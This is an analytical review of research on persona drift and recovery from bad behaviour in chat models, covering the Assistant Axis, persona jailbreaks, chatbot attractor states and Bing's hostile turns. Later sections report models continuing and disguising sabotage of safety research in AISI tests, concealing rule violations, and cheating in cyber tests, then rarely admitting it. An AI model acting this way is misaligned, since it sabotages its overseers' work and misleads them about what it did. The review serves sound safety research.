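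Li and colleagues suspect that models drift because they attend less to the system prompt as a conversation goes on. When a model computes the next token, it divides a fixed amount of attention among all earlier tokens. In one part of a smaller LLaMA2 model, the system prompt's share stayed roughly level within each reply but dropped sharply between replies. The researchers call this explanation a hypothesis because they observed only that attention and obedience to the prompt fall together. If they are right, repeating the instruction should reduce drift.

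The experiment measured whether chatbots followed instructions, many of them about format, and did not measure harm or deception. Every test question came while a chatbot was drifting away from its instructions, so the results show roughly how fast chatbots drift but not how often they return to following instructions.

### How the Assistant Axis measures a persona

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for drift inside the model. As a model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations, which one can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They used three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and located characters in this space as follows.

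1. With the help of another language model, they drew up 275 roles, ranging from reviewer and consultant to ghost and leviathan, and five system prompts for each role.
2. Each model answered 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. One question asked how it views people who take credit for others' work.
3. A judge model sorted the answers by how fully they played the role, and the researchers dropped those that didn't.
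4. They averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get a point for each role, and did the same for answers that the model gave as its ordinary self, the Assistant.
5. They subtracted the average of the role points from the Assistant's point.

The result is a direction in the space, the Assistant Axis:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{Assistant}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \bar h_r.$$

Here $\bar h_r$ is the point for role $r$, and $R$ is the number of role points. The position of any later reply's activations along $v$ shows how close that reply is to the Assistant.

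A direction built this way necessarily separates the Assistant from the average role. More surprisingly, it nearly matches the direction along which the roles differ most from one another, which the researchers computed without using the Assistant. Consultants and reviewers lie near the Assistant at one end of that direction, and bards and ghosts lie at the other.

The axis also affects behaviour. When the researchers pushed a model's activations away from the Assistant, it became more likely to give up its identity. When told to act as an economist, Qwen normally still said that a lab had developed it, but with this push it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Pushing the other way made models more resistant to jailbreaks that prompt them to play a harmful character. Without that push, these jailbreaks drew harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time.

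### Which conversations cause drift

Lu and colleagues then had three other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations in each of four areas. None of the simulated users attempted a jailbreak. In coding and writing, the tested models mostly stayed in the Assistant's range. In therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI, they moved much further away. The pattern held for all three tested models and all three simulated users, though Gemma also drifted somewhat when users wanted creative writing in a particular voice.

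In these experiments, drift depended far more on the subject of a conversation than on its length, whereas step 6 of Nardo's argument links the risk to length. A model drifted a long way over fifteen turns of questions about its inner life, but hardly at all over fifteen turns of debugging.

To test whether drift leads to harm, the researchers combined each of the 275 roles with ten harmless opening questions. After each of these 2,750 openings, they asked 440 harmful questions, one at a time, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the model gave a harmful answer next. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance from the Assistant accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation. Models near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers.

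Distance from the Assistant alone doesn't identify a villain, however. The angel and the demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. The axis measures persona and the follow-up questions measured harm, but neither tests for deception. A deceiver who is still imitating the Assistant might well be at the Assistant end of the axis until he reveals himself.

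### Does the last message matter more than the last position?

A model can be trapped in a character only if its earlier replies affect its later ones. If a reply's position on the axis depends mainly on the position of the previous reply, the model could stay away from the Assistant whatever the user writes. The user can bring it back by changing the subject if the position depends mainly on their latest message.

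Lu and colleagues converted each user message into a list of numbers representing its meaning and used those numbers to predict the position of the model's reply. The message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position, depending on the model, but for only 10% of the variation in the change in position from the previous reply. They conclude that position depends more on the latest message than on the previous position.

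The figures are consistent with the model's previous position having no effect on its current one. Suppose the latest message determines 65% of the variation in position and chance determines the rest. Messages in one conversation resemble each other, so successive messages tend to lead to similar positions. If their effects have a correlation of 0.55, the latest message accounts for about 10% of the variation in the change from one position to the next.

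These results also fit a model whose position carries over in full from one turn to the next. Suppose each conversation pushes the model by a fixed amount per turn, on top of random steps, and the size of the push can be determined from the user's message. If the message accounts for 10% of the variation in a single step, it accounts for 53% of the variation in position after ten turns, because the pushes add up while the random steps partly cancel.

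Neither prediction used the previous position as an input, so we can't use these figures to decide between the two. A better test would be to give the same message to models that have drifted by different amounts and compare the replies.

One of the paper's case studies comes close to this. The researchers told Qwen to play an information broker who arranges insider trading, and its position moved far from the Assistant. Questions about the broker's past moved it further away, but practical requests, such as how a hobby trader should do research, gradually brought it back into the Assistant's range. When the user then asked about obtaining a fake passport, the model refused in half of the repeated runs, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions.

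Lu and colleagues say that this demonstrates an "Assistant attractor", which would mean that the model tends to return to the good character. The recovery was gradual and incomplete. One practical question wasn't enough to bring Qwen back, and the earlier conversation still led it to help with the passport in the other half of the runs. So the broker role kept influencing Qwen's answers, but Qwen could leave it. This is a single conversation, though, and the model was playing the broker openly at the user's request, so the conversation didn't reveal a hidden character.

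In other case studies, the simulated user never changed the subject and the model never returned to the Assistant. In one, Qwen began by hedging about whether it was conscious. Later, after the user had mentioned a worried family, it assured the user that they were not losing touch with reality. In another, Llama encouraged a user in emotional distress who had expressed suicidal thoughts. These are serious harms, but they don't show that the model was trapped, because constant pressure from the user would keep it away from the Assistant either way.

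The researchers replayed these conversations with a correction called activation capping, which prevents activations from falling below a threshold $\tau$ on the axis:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0).$$

Here $h$ is the model's activations, $v$ has length one, and $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the position on the axis. The formula raises a position below $\tau$ to exactly $\tau$ and changes nothing above it, where the minimum is zero.

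The replay used the same user messages as before, including those that responded to the drifting model. With the cap, Qwen gave measured answers about consciousness and Llama recognised the signs of distress, so the messages alone were not enough to produce the harmful replies. In a separate test, capping also cut harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four ability tests. The three models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and none used step-by-step reasoning, so larger models may drift differently.

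### Whether drift levels off

In *Drift No More?* (2025), Dongre, Rossi and colleagues tested the common belief that drift keeps growing as a conversation gets longer. They used GPT-4.1 as a reference for good behaviour, gave it the original goal and the same conversation as the model under test, and compared the two models' next-token probabilities. Their measure, $D_t$, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of GPT-4.1's probabilities from the tested model's on turn $t$, which is zero if the two agree exactly.

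In one task, a model rewrote a passage over eight turns as three bullet points, in an academic tone and within a word limit, while the user increasingly asked for a chatty style and personal anecdotes. In the other, a model played a customer with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard or booking a flight. In both tasks, the divergence moved up and down within a band and did not keep growing.

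The researchers then checked whether a large divergence tends to shrink on the next turn. They fitted a straight line to the change,

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t,$$

and estimated the level at which the divergence settles as $-a/b$. The slope $b$ is also informative about memory. Moving $D_t$ to the right-hand side gives $D_{t+1} = a + (1+b)D_t$, so $1+b$ is the fraction of any unusual divergence that carries over to the next turn. A trap would need a fraction near one.

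| Model | Reminders of the goal | Slope $b$ | Fraction carried over | Estimated level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.96 | 0.04 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | −1.25 | −0.25 | 0.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | No | −1.05 | −0.05 | 14.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | Yes | −1.01 | −0.01 | 15.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | No | −1.43 | −0.43 | 20.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Yes | −2.44 | −1.44 | 17.6 |

Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative slopes as a restoring force that pulls a drifting model back. But a series of unrelated random numbers would also give a slope of −1, because a high number is usually followed by a lower one. For LLaMA-3.1-70B, almost none of the deviation in one turn seems to carry over to the next. This counts against an absorbing state as much as a restoring force would, because a model can't be stuck in a deviation that doesn't persist.

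The slopes are rough estimates. Taken literally, the last row means that each deviation from 17.6 reverses direction and grows by 44% on the next turn, so the divergence would never settle there. An eight-turn run contains only seven changes, and a slope fitted to so few tends to be negative even when nothing pulls the values back.

The reminders restated the original goal partway through the conversation. In the customer task, they reduced the average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised the scores that another model gave the replies for alignment with the goal by 16% to 27%. The researchers describe the fall in the estimated level as consistent, but their estimate for LLaMA-3.1-70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7. Reminders are useful to developers, but they are new text from outside, so their effect doesn't mean that the model would have recovered unaided.

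Part of the plateau in divergence may be a permanent difference between the small model and GPT-4.1, because the two differ on the first turn, before any drift can occur. The measure would also miss any drift that affects both models alike, since GPT-4.1 continues the same conversation. Dongre and colleagues measured how closely models followed a goal and did not test for harm or deception.

### Where pairs of chatbots end up

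If a human keeps changing the subject, it is hard to tell where a model would drift on its own. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate each other without a human for 20 turns on 20 controversial topics, with one side supporting a proposal and the other opposing it. Some debates were between two copies of the same model and others between different models.

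They converted every reply into a point in a 384-dimensional space, using a program that places texts with similar meanings close together. To compare debates on different topics, they subtracted each topic's average point. A model's endpoints are the points for its last replies, and the question is whether these form a region of their own.

Ko and Geiping compute a separation score for each model. They take the average squared distance between the model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model, and divide it by the average squared distance of the model's own endpoints from their centre. The scores ran from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash, and Ko and Geiping take any score above one as a sign of separate regions.

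This is too generous. If models $A$ and $B$ have spreads $W_A$ and $W_B$ and centres $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, the average squared distance between their endpoints is always

$$W_A + W_B + \|\mu_A-\mu_B\|^2.$$

The score after dividing by $W_A$ is never less than one, however much the models overlap. Suppose two identical models each end at −1 half of the time and at +1 the other half. Each has a spread of 1. The squared distance between an endpoint of one and an endpoint of the other is 0 half of the time and 4 the other half, which averages 2, so identical models score 2. Four of the eight models in the experiment scored below 2, but a low score doesn't prove that regions overlap, since the nearest model may just have a much smaller spread.

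There is better evidence that the regions are real. Conversations between copies of different models began close together and moved apart over the 20 turns. Selected debates ended in similar places when repeated with different random choices. Conversations still separated by model when both sides were neutral discussants.

The regions also correspond to recognisable habits. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1 on eight traits. Claude Haiku averaged 0.331 for commenting on the conversation itself, compared with 0.116 for Qwen 3.5. Grok 4.1 was the most argumentative, and Nemotron scored high for both intensity and agreement.

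When different models debated, they usually ended closer together than they did when each talked with a copy of itself. Ko and Geiping measured how far each model moved along the line from its own usual endpoint to its partner's, where 0 means no movement and 1 means it drew level with its partner's endpoint. Claude Haiku moved 0.27 of the way on average, and GPT-4.1 nano moved 0.67. Claude Haiku's partners also commented on the conversation more than they did with their own copies, so the influence is visible in the text as well as in these measurements.

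Some of this pull may be an artefact. If a model's endpoint in one debate was unusual, its endpoint in a second will probably be closer to its average, and some of that movement counts as movement towards the partner. The models also moved sideways, by about 0.8 of the distance between the two usual endpoints, so much of the change was towards neither model's usual endpoint.

In the debates, the models filled in a questionnaire about the topic after every turn. The GPT, Gemini and Qwen models generally moved towards neutral answers whether they had been told to support or oppose the proposal, which suggests that the assigned role was fading. GPT models told to oppose a proposal became more supportive as the debate went on, which could be a case of a model turning into the opposite of its assigned character, a little like Bob coming to like croissants. But that explanation is more complicated,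 because it requires a hidden opponent inside every supporter and a hidden supporter inside every opponent.

The experiment measured style and stance, and the regions it found are attractors only in the loose sense that conversations tend to end there. Each model kept the same partner throughout, and nobody tried to move a model after it had settled, so the results don't include a return rate. They do show that where a model ends up depends on its partner. The models settled into habits of debate, and no villainous character was common to them.

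### The spiritual bliss state

The best-known attractor in conversations between chatbots is a kind of mystical contentment. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a long report on the model's behaviour and safety tests, describes conversations in which two copies of the model talked with no task. The conversations typically began with greetings, moved on to consciousness, and ended in spiritual poetry, emojis and messages representing silence. The researcher who ran the experiments recalls in *Claude Finds God*, published in the magazine Asterisk, that basically all of the conversations followed this path, with "spirals of gratitude" in the middle.

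In 200 such conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in all but one. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emojis. Anthropic had not trained the model to do this and called the state a "remarkably strong and unexpected attractor". These counts measure subject and style, and although a model writing this way is of little use, it isn't deceiving or harming anybody.

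According to Ko and Geiping, the blogger Scott Alexander has suggested that the two copies amplify a small bias. Each would reply a little more warmly than its partner, and the increases would compound. If every message were 10% more intense than the one before, the intensity would roughly double in 7 turns and grow 17-fold in 30. This would fit another observation in the system card. When the models could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually after expressing gratitude but before reaching the mystical stage.

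Amplification works differently from the collapse in Nardo's argument. Each message is only slightly more effusive than the last, so no single act needs to rule out the earlier character. Not every tendency is amplified. In Ko and Geiping's neutral discussions between copies of the same model, opinions settled at a level typical of that model instead of becoming more and more extreme.

Spiritual bliss also appeared in tests for dangerous behaviour. Anthropic had an automated auditor give Claude Opus 4 tasks or roles, some of them harmful, and about 13% of these conversations reached the state within 50 turns. In one transcript, the model starts by planning a criminal network with untraceable payments and hidden drop-off points. By the middle it describes profound beauty in the system, and at the end it writes short lines about a gateless gate.

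This is a counterexample to the idea that a model in a harmful role can only stay there or get worse, though it isn't a return to the Assistant. When Lu and colleagues pushed Llama and Gemma very far from the Assistant, those models also produced mystical, poetic prose, so at the far end of the axis they sound more like mystics than villains. The 13% includes conversations with harmless roles, so it isn't the rate at which models abandon harmful ones.

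Later Claude models seem to settle on other subjects. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a third party's summary of further tests with 200 conversations per model, reports that consciousness was the most common topic for Claude Opus 4 (about 35% of conversations) and Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72%). For Claude Opus 4.6, it was performativity (about 46%). Claude Haiku 4.5 most often talked about the conversation itself (about half), a habit it also showed in the debates.

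## Whether models return to good behaviour after a bad turn

Nardo's evidence that bad behaviour is permanent came from conversations in February 2023 in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned rude or rebellious. Nardo claimed that nobody had seen it become polite again. One of these conversations began with a question about when the film *Avatar* was showing.

Nardo's explanation was that polite people are always polite, while rude people are sometimes polite too. If so, a chatbot playing a rude character should still write some polite replies. A Bing that never wrote another polite reply would be more like the deceiver in Shlomi's example, who writes only B's after his first B.

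### Which transcripts people shared

Nardo pointed readers to a post that listed examples of Bing behaving badly. These are a poor sample for measuring recovery, because people shared them for being striking, and users have little reason to spend ten more turns correcting a chatbot that has just insulted them. Suppose a hostile chatbot has a 20% chance of recovering on each turn, and users give up three turns after the first hostile reply. About half of the conversations will then end without a recovery. If people share only those, the shared conversations will include no recoveries, whatever the true rate is.

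Aaron Scher disputed the observation in the comments. He considered the Bing examples mixed, since Bing sometimes went back to normal. He had also tried a role-playing jailbreak on ChatGPT and got one harmful reply, but ChatGPT behaved well again when he made further requests, though he hadn't tested this rigorously. Another commenter used Nardo's own prompt, got an answer that the model should have refused, and continued the story at some length. The model then refused to discuss anything forbidden. The commenter wondered whether OpenAI had fixed the problem or the new prompts were just bad.

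Nardo explained that refusal differently, arguing that the added text no longer resembled the fiction people post online, so the model became more willing to break character. This may well be right, but it concedes a lot, because if a rebel character disappears when the story becomes less convincing, how long the character lasts depends on what the user writes next.

Zachary Witten, who raised the objection about double agents, thought that a user could bring Bing back to good behaviour by congratulating it on having tricked its creators into thinking it was hostile, and suggesting that the two of them could now talk as friends. In the mixture, a message like this raises the weight of characters who were only pretending to be bad. If these characters start with 5% of the weight, and the message is 50 times as likely in a story about one of them as in a story about a real villain, their weight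 rises to 72%. Witten reported no test of the idea.

Another commenter observed that it is hard to write a story that nobody can ruin by adding to it. Additions can also repair a story that has already gone wrong, since anyone who can add to it can write a reconciliation.

### A return to good behaviour or a disguise

Nardo replied by asking Scher why we should assume that the character who refused the second request was sincere, when he could be a deceiver who had gone back to pretending.

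Behaviour alone can't show whether a deceptive character persists if that character could have any habits. A deceiver who slips once and then behaves perfectly forever writes the same text from then on as a sincere character who slipped once, so no number of conversations could distinguish them. But a lasting recovery would still refute the claim that bad *behaviour* is permanent in that conversation, so Nardo's reply defends only the claim that the bad *character* is permanent.

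The reply also weakens Nardo's own evidence. The chatbot's failure to turn polite again in a few Bing transcripts supports the conjecture only if a collapsed chatbot is less likely to turn polite again than one that hasn't collapsed. In that case, a return to politeness must count against the conjecture.

The reply becomes testable once we specify how often the deceiver praises croissants. Suppose Bob the croissant-hater starts with a 10% chance of being a deceiver, who praises them on 5% of turns, and a single compliment raises that chance to 98%. If he then goes back to insulting croissants because the deceiver has resumed his disguise, he has a 91% chance of praising them again within 50 turns, compared with 10% if he has returned to his original mixture. A researcher can test these predictions by continuing the conversation and measuring the relapse rate. A high rate wouldn't prove deceit,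 though, because Bob would also relapse if he were merely moody.

Evidence from inside the model could help detect a deceiver who never relapses. One commenter reasoned that a model able to act against a character's ideals must somehow distinguish the good character's text from his opposite's, so developers might be able to detect the switch. The Assistant Axis would probably miss a disguised deceiver. A more direct sign would be internal activity that researchers have linked to concealment. According to *Overview*, a third party's notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, earlier versions of that model deliberately covered up rule violations while features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active inside them.

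A researcher could check whether features for concealment stay active after a model has apologised and returned to its task. If they fell back to their level before the bad act, disguise would be a poor explanation for the model's return to good behaviour. If they stayed active, the result would be harder to interpret, because a model honestly discussing its earlier cover-up might also activate them.

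### Why one bad turn may lead to another

Even when bad behaviour persists, a change of character is only one possible cause. A language model continues patterns, so it may simply be imitating a recent bad answer. The user may also keep writing messages like the one that produced the first bad answer. In the *Avatar* conversation, the user and Bing disagreed, and each hostile reply gave the user something new to object to.

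Each of these causes should lead to different behaviour later in the conversation. If the user is the cause, a neutral message should end the bad behaviour. If the model is copying a pattern, the behaviour should weaken when the next question looks nothing like the earlier ones. If the model is playing a villain, it should keep playing one when the subject changes, although some conversations may give it no opportunity to act like one.

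When a model stays sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear, the user may well be the cause. According to *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026), an earlier test called SycEval found that a model that has given in to a user's assertion often keeps seeking agreement on later turns. Ko and Geiping cite a similar finding, that the loss of accuracy from sycophancy compounds over several turns. In both cases, a user who repeats a false claim renews the pressure, so the model may be giving in again on each turn rather than being stuck in a sycophantic character.

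### Wrong turns in ordinary tasks

Laban and Hayashi (2025) write in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* that when a model takes a wrong turn in a conversation, it gets lost and does not recover. This resembles Nardo's claim but concerns ordinary work. They simulated conversations with 15 models on six generation tasks, giving the instructions either in a single message or gradually over several turns. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions came gradually, or 35% lower according to one of the paper's figures. They attribute the drop to some loss of ability and a large loss of reliability, meaning that the same model did well in some attempts and badly in others.

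As with drift, the size of the drop doesn't show how often models recover. A model that has a 10% chance of going wrong on each of five turns and never recovers is wrong at the end of 41% of conversations. A model that has a 30% chance of going wrong on each turn, but a 50% chance of recovering on each turn after it has gone wrong, is wrong at the end of 37%.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute the explanation. They argue that the drop comes from a gap between what the user means and how the model interprets it, rather than from a loss of ability. Their method for closing this gap reduced the drop significantly in a range of models. If they are right, many of these models aren't trapped and would do better if they interpreted the user correctly.

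In either case, the model fails because it lacks competence, and a bad character isn't needed to explain the failure. A model that guesses too early what a user wants and then builds on the guess isn't deceiving anybody. Pressure from the user is an unlikely cause, because the user in these simulations supplies missing details and doesn't argue for the mistake. Copying is more plausible, because the model's earlier attempts stay in the conversation and it may reuse them.

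### How long bad runs last

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) estimated the rates used in the two-state model. They asked three open models, Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, questions from existing tests. They ran 100 conversations for each model and set of questions. Each conversation had 20 alternating user and model turns, and each question resembled the one before it. A program then labelled whether each answer showed a certain behaviour.

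They studied three behaviours: giving false answers to trivia questions, refusing requests from SORRY-Bench and Do-Not-Answer (two collections meant to test whether models refuse when they should), and sycophancy. They tested sycophancy with two kinds of simulated user. The confident user claims expertise and gives a wrong answer, and the model fails by agreeing. The diffident user gives the right answer while apologising for usually being wrong, and the model fails by not confirming the answer.

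The table gives their averages for the three open models. For the refusal tests, answering counts as the bad behaviour. The last column is the average length of a run of bad answers in a two-state chain with these rates.

| Bad behaviour | Chance after a bad answer | Chance after a good answer | Average bad run |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answer, Natural Questions | 74% | 62% | 3.8 answers |
| False answer, TriviaQA | 44% | 32% | 1.8 |
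| Not confirming a diffident user's right answer | 55% | 23% | 2.2 |
| Agreeing with a confident user's wrong answer | 25% | 11% | 1.3 |
| Answering a SORRY-Bench request | 67% | 10% | 3.0 |
| Answering a Do-Not-Answer request | 70% | 11% | 3.3 |

In every row, a bad answer makes another bad answer more likely, as expected if models were updating on their own behaviour. But the models return to good answers far too often for the bad state to be absorbing. The longest runs of bad answers come from Natural Questions, where the models often failed after correct answers too, so the difficulty of the questions explains most of the length of these runs.

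The refusal tests go against Nardo's asymmetry. After answering a request it was supposed to refuse, a model had a 30% to 33% chance of refusing the next one, but after refusing, it had only a 10% or 11% chance of answering the next. Runs of refusals therefore lasted about nine or ten answers, three times as long as runs of compliance. Part of this difference may come from the set-up, since every refusal conversation opened with an example in which the assistant refused. Answering also did not always do harm. For example, one request asked what precautions Bloomberg takes to protect its data, and Qwen described common security measures.

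Simhi and colleagues summarise persistence by adding the chance of staying in one state to the chance of staying in the other. The sum is 1 if the previous answer makes no difference, and it averaged 1.31. Subtracting 1 from the sum gives the fraction of any difference that carries over from one answer to the next. This fraction is about 0.58 for the refusal tests and about 0.12 for false answers. In the refusal tests, 7% of the effect of a first answer therefore remains after five more, while for false answers almost none remains after two.

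The sum is less useful for testing Nardo's conjecture, because it treats good and bad states alike. A chatbot that never leaves the bad state and has an 80% chance of staying in the good one each turn has a sum of 1.8, and the sum is the same if the two states are swapped.

The program labelled answers by looking for set phrases such as "I cannot", and a manual check of 900 answers found that 6.5% of the labels were wrong. If these errors are random and half of the answers are bad, the measured persistence is about a quarter lower than the true value. Correcting for this would make the estimated runs of bad answers somewhat longer, but not permanent.

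The researchers also tested two commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, but not on refusals, because separate filters could have interfered. On trivia questions, the sums were between 1.02 and 1.14. With the diffident user, they were 1.23 for GPT-5 and 1.40 for Claude. With the confident user, they were 1.05 for GPT-5 and 0.99 for Claude, so Claude was no more likely to give in to a false claim right after giving in to another.

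### The same question after a good or a bad answer

Bad answers can cluster when similar questions come together, even if earlier turns have no effect on the model's answers. A model that answers questions about football well and questions about opera badly will make a run of mistakes during the opera questions, then seem to recover when the topic changes. Likewise, if a model tends to answer questions about privacy and refuse questions about weapons, its refusals will come in runs.

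Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions so that the subject kept changing, and most of the persistence disappeared. They conclude that history's influence depends on a coherent conversation. But shuffling would also break up clusters of difficult questions, so the result is equally consistent with a model that ignores history.

A further experiment with LLaMA separates the two explanations. It used only questions that the model had sometimes answered well and sometimes badly, and compared its answers to the same question after a good answer and after a bad one. The history changed the chance of refusing by 17 percentage points for SORRY-Bench and by 5 for Do-Not-Answer. In the main experiment, which averaged three models, these gaps had been 57 and 59 points. The gap for false answers was about 3 points, down from 12 or 13. More of the effect on sycophancy remained, with gaps of 20 points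 for the diffident user and 13 for the confident one.

History does affect the next answer, as the researchers say, but the similarity of the questions seems to explain most of the persistence in refusals. The comparison is imperfect because LLaMA alone may differ from the average of the three models. But history should have the most effect on questions that a model answers inconsistently, so its effect on an ordinary question is probably even smaller.

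The questions in these conversations were fixed in advance and the user never reacted to an answer, so escalating pressure can't be the cause. A change of character is also a poor explanation for the main result, because a character who has decided to be unhelpful or dishonest has no reason to reform when the subject changes from geography to music. The effect that remains when the question is held constant looks more like copying. The influence of earlier answers supports this to some extent, since the latest answer mattered most and those two or three answers back had a smaller effect in the same direction. A mixture that retained all the evidence would give each answer similar weight, unless the evidence was already so strong that more made little difference.

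### The "geometric trap"

Simhi and colleagues also looked for persistence in the models' activations. They recorded the activations at the first token of each answer, about 85% of the way through the model's layers, and averaged them separately for answers with and without a given behaviour. The angle between the two averages was 34 to 67 degrees for refusals, 15 to 28 degrees for sycophancy, and 6 to 14 degrees for false answers.

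Behaviours with larger angles also persisted more, with a correlation of 0.78 across the 18 combinations of model and question set. The researchers describe this as a geometric trap, in which a model has to make a large turn to leave its current state. But when they shuffled the questions, the persistence mostly disappeared while the angles stayed about the same. So a large angle isn't enough to trap a model. It may only mean that the model distinguishes clearly between refusing and answering.

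Their other measurement bears more directly on Nardo's question about disguise. When a model switched between good and bad behaviour, its activations usually covered only part of the angle, 77% on average, so some trace of the earlier state remained. Models that turned bad kept about as much trace of having been good as models that returned to good behaviour kept of having been bad. Averaged over the six question sets, returns to good behaviour covered 75% of the angle and switches to bad behaviour covered 79%, a small gap compared with the differences between models. If the returns were disguises, one would expect them to be clearly less complete than the switches to bad behaviour.

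The missing part of the turn may also have a more ordinary explanation. A model is most likely to change its behaviour on borderline questions, and its activations on those questions may lie between the two averages regardless of what came before.

### Starting a model in the middle of sabotage

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, has tested what models do after sabotage, which is more serious than false answers or excessive agreement and much closer to an act that would reveal a deceptive character. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (April 2026) describes tests in which models work as research agents inside an AI company. A separate model first writes a realistic record of an agent sabotaging safety research, including its reasoning. The testers cut this record off at various points and give it to the model under test as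 its own history. The model can then either continue the sabotage or report and correct it.

AISI tested four Claude models and also compared what they told users with the reasoning they wrote before acting, to find cases where a model reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as harmless. The last column covers continued sabotage attempts whose earlier history included reasoning about sabotage, and gives the share that were such cases.

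| Model | Actively continued the sabotage | Disguised it when continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 5–8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% | 5–8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | no cases |

None of the models sabotaged research spontaneously in AISI's other scenarios, so the bad history affected three of the four. Yet in at least 93% of cases the models didn't actively continue the sabotage. That isn't quite the same as recovering, because a model could stop without mentioning what had happened, leaving the user with the damage.

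These rates are hard to reconcile with step 3 of Nardo's argument, in which one revealing act reduces the sincere character's weight to almost nothing. Suppose a saboteur halfway through a plan carries on 90% of the time, and a sincere character never does. Mythos Preview carries on 7% of the time, so the saboteur would have only about 8% of the weight, even after the model has read a record of its own sabotage. Either the record lowers the sincere character's weight much less than step 3 requires, or the saboteur started with almost no weight. If he started at 1 in 10,000, for example, the record would have multiplied his odds by about 840 and still left him much less likely than the sincere character.

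A third possibility is that the model doesn't treat the record as its own, because another model wrote it. The model being tested may detect unfamiliar habits of reasoning or simply assess the record as someone else's work. AISI points out that one model could take over another's work in practice when several models share a project. But the test then measures whether a model adopts another model's plan rather than whether it can abandon its own.

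Nardo's rejoinder also applies here, and AISI takes a form of it seriously. All four models could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when asked. A saboteur might therefore stop because it recognised the test, and resume later. The test ends with a single continuation, so it gives no relapse rate that could rule this out.

The behaviour behind Mythos Preview's 65% is the closest to a deceiver in Nardo's sense, since the model carried on with a harmful plan and hid it. The agents worked without human intervention, so no user was pushing it. Copying could explain part of the figure if the records already contained disguised work. It doesn't easily explain why the other models disguised their continuations so much less often, and AISI says it is uncertain about the cause. Even if the testers had run Opus 4.7 once in each of the 297 scenarios in AISI's whole suite, its zero cases would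 still be compatible with a true rate of about 1%.

Other tests that start from an existing text have mixed results. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, from the same set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, covers a test that resampled transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Mythos Preview was less destructive than Opus 4.6 in both versions of the test that began with supplied text, although it continued the sabotage in AISI's testing about twice as often. A model that is less reckless with files isn't necessarily quicker to abandon a dishonest plan. Recovery also doesn't always improve from one model to the next. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment but slightly more susceptible to prefilling, in which somebody else writes the beginning of the model's reply.

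### Whether models admit to cheating

Experiments that supply a model with a history of bad behaviour don't show what it does after misbehaving on its own. AISI's cybersecurity tests provide some evidence, because models often cheated in them without being prompted to. In these tests, a model has to break into a simulated system, within set limits, to find a hidden sequence of letters and numbers. AISI counts it as cheating if the model leaves the permitted area or does something the rules explicitly forbid.

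All five leading models cheated in one round of tests, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When asked afterwards whether they had cheated, the models called their behaviour wrong less than half of the time.

An honest admission would have been a kind of return to good behaviour, but the models mostly didn't make one. They may have been concealing what they did, as Nardo's theory would suggest. Or they may have disagreed about the rules, since a model that took a shortcut because it thought the shortcut was acceptable would probably say the same when questioned. Comparing each model's answer with its reasoning at the time would help to distinguish these explanations. If a model had described the act as forbidden before doing it and as permitted when questioned, disagreement would be an unlikely explanation.

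### Teaching a model to recover

If recovery depends on the texts a model has learned from, developers can write texts in which characters recover. Two commenters on Nardo's post suggested this in 2023. One accepted that deceivers seldom become sincere in ordinary writing, but saw no reason this had to hold for the text used in RLHF. The other proposed training on conversations in which the assistant never turns into its opposite and corrects itself after small deviations. A model would then learn that helpful assistants are a separate kind of character that doesn't follow the patterns of fiction.

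One commenter guessed that the training texts contain 19 exposed villains for every hero who returns to good behaviour. If so, a developer could give a character who has done something bad an even chance of recovering by making recoveries 19 times as common, without removing any villains from the training data.

But the added conversations have to contain mistakes, and a model trained on all of their text will also learn to make them. Suppose a chatbot goes bad on 1% of turns and recovers on 5%. In the long run, it is bad 17% of the time. If the training raises the recovery rate to 50% but doubles the rate of going bad, the chatbot is bad 3.8% of the time. The developer could do better by training the model only on the words that follow each mistake. If that keeps the rate of going bad at 1%, the chatbot is bad 2% of the time.

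Safety research has since used Nardo's vocabulary for the opposite case, in which the absorbing state is safe. According to Simhi and colleagues, Kao and others (2025) model text generation as a Markov process and study how quickly unsafe text is absorbed into safe behaviour. If a model learns to refuse after any harmful beginning, and never to resume after refusing, refusal is the state it can't leave.

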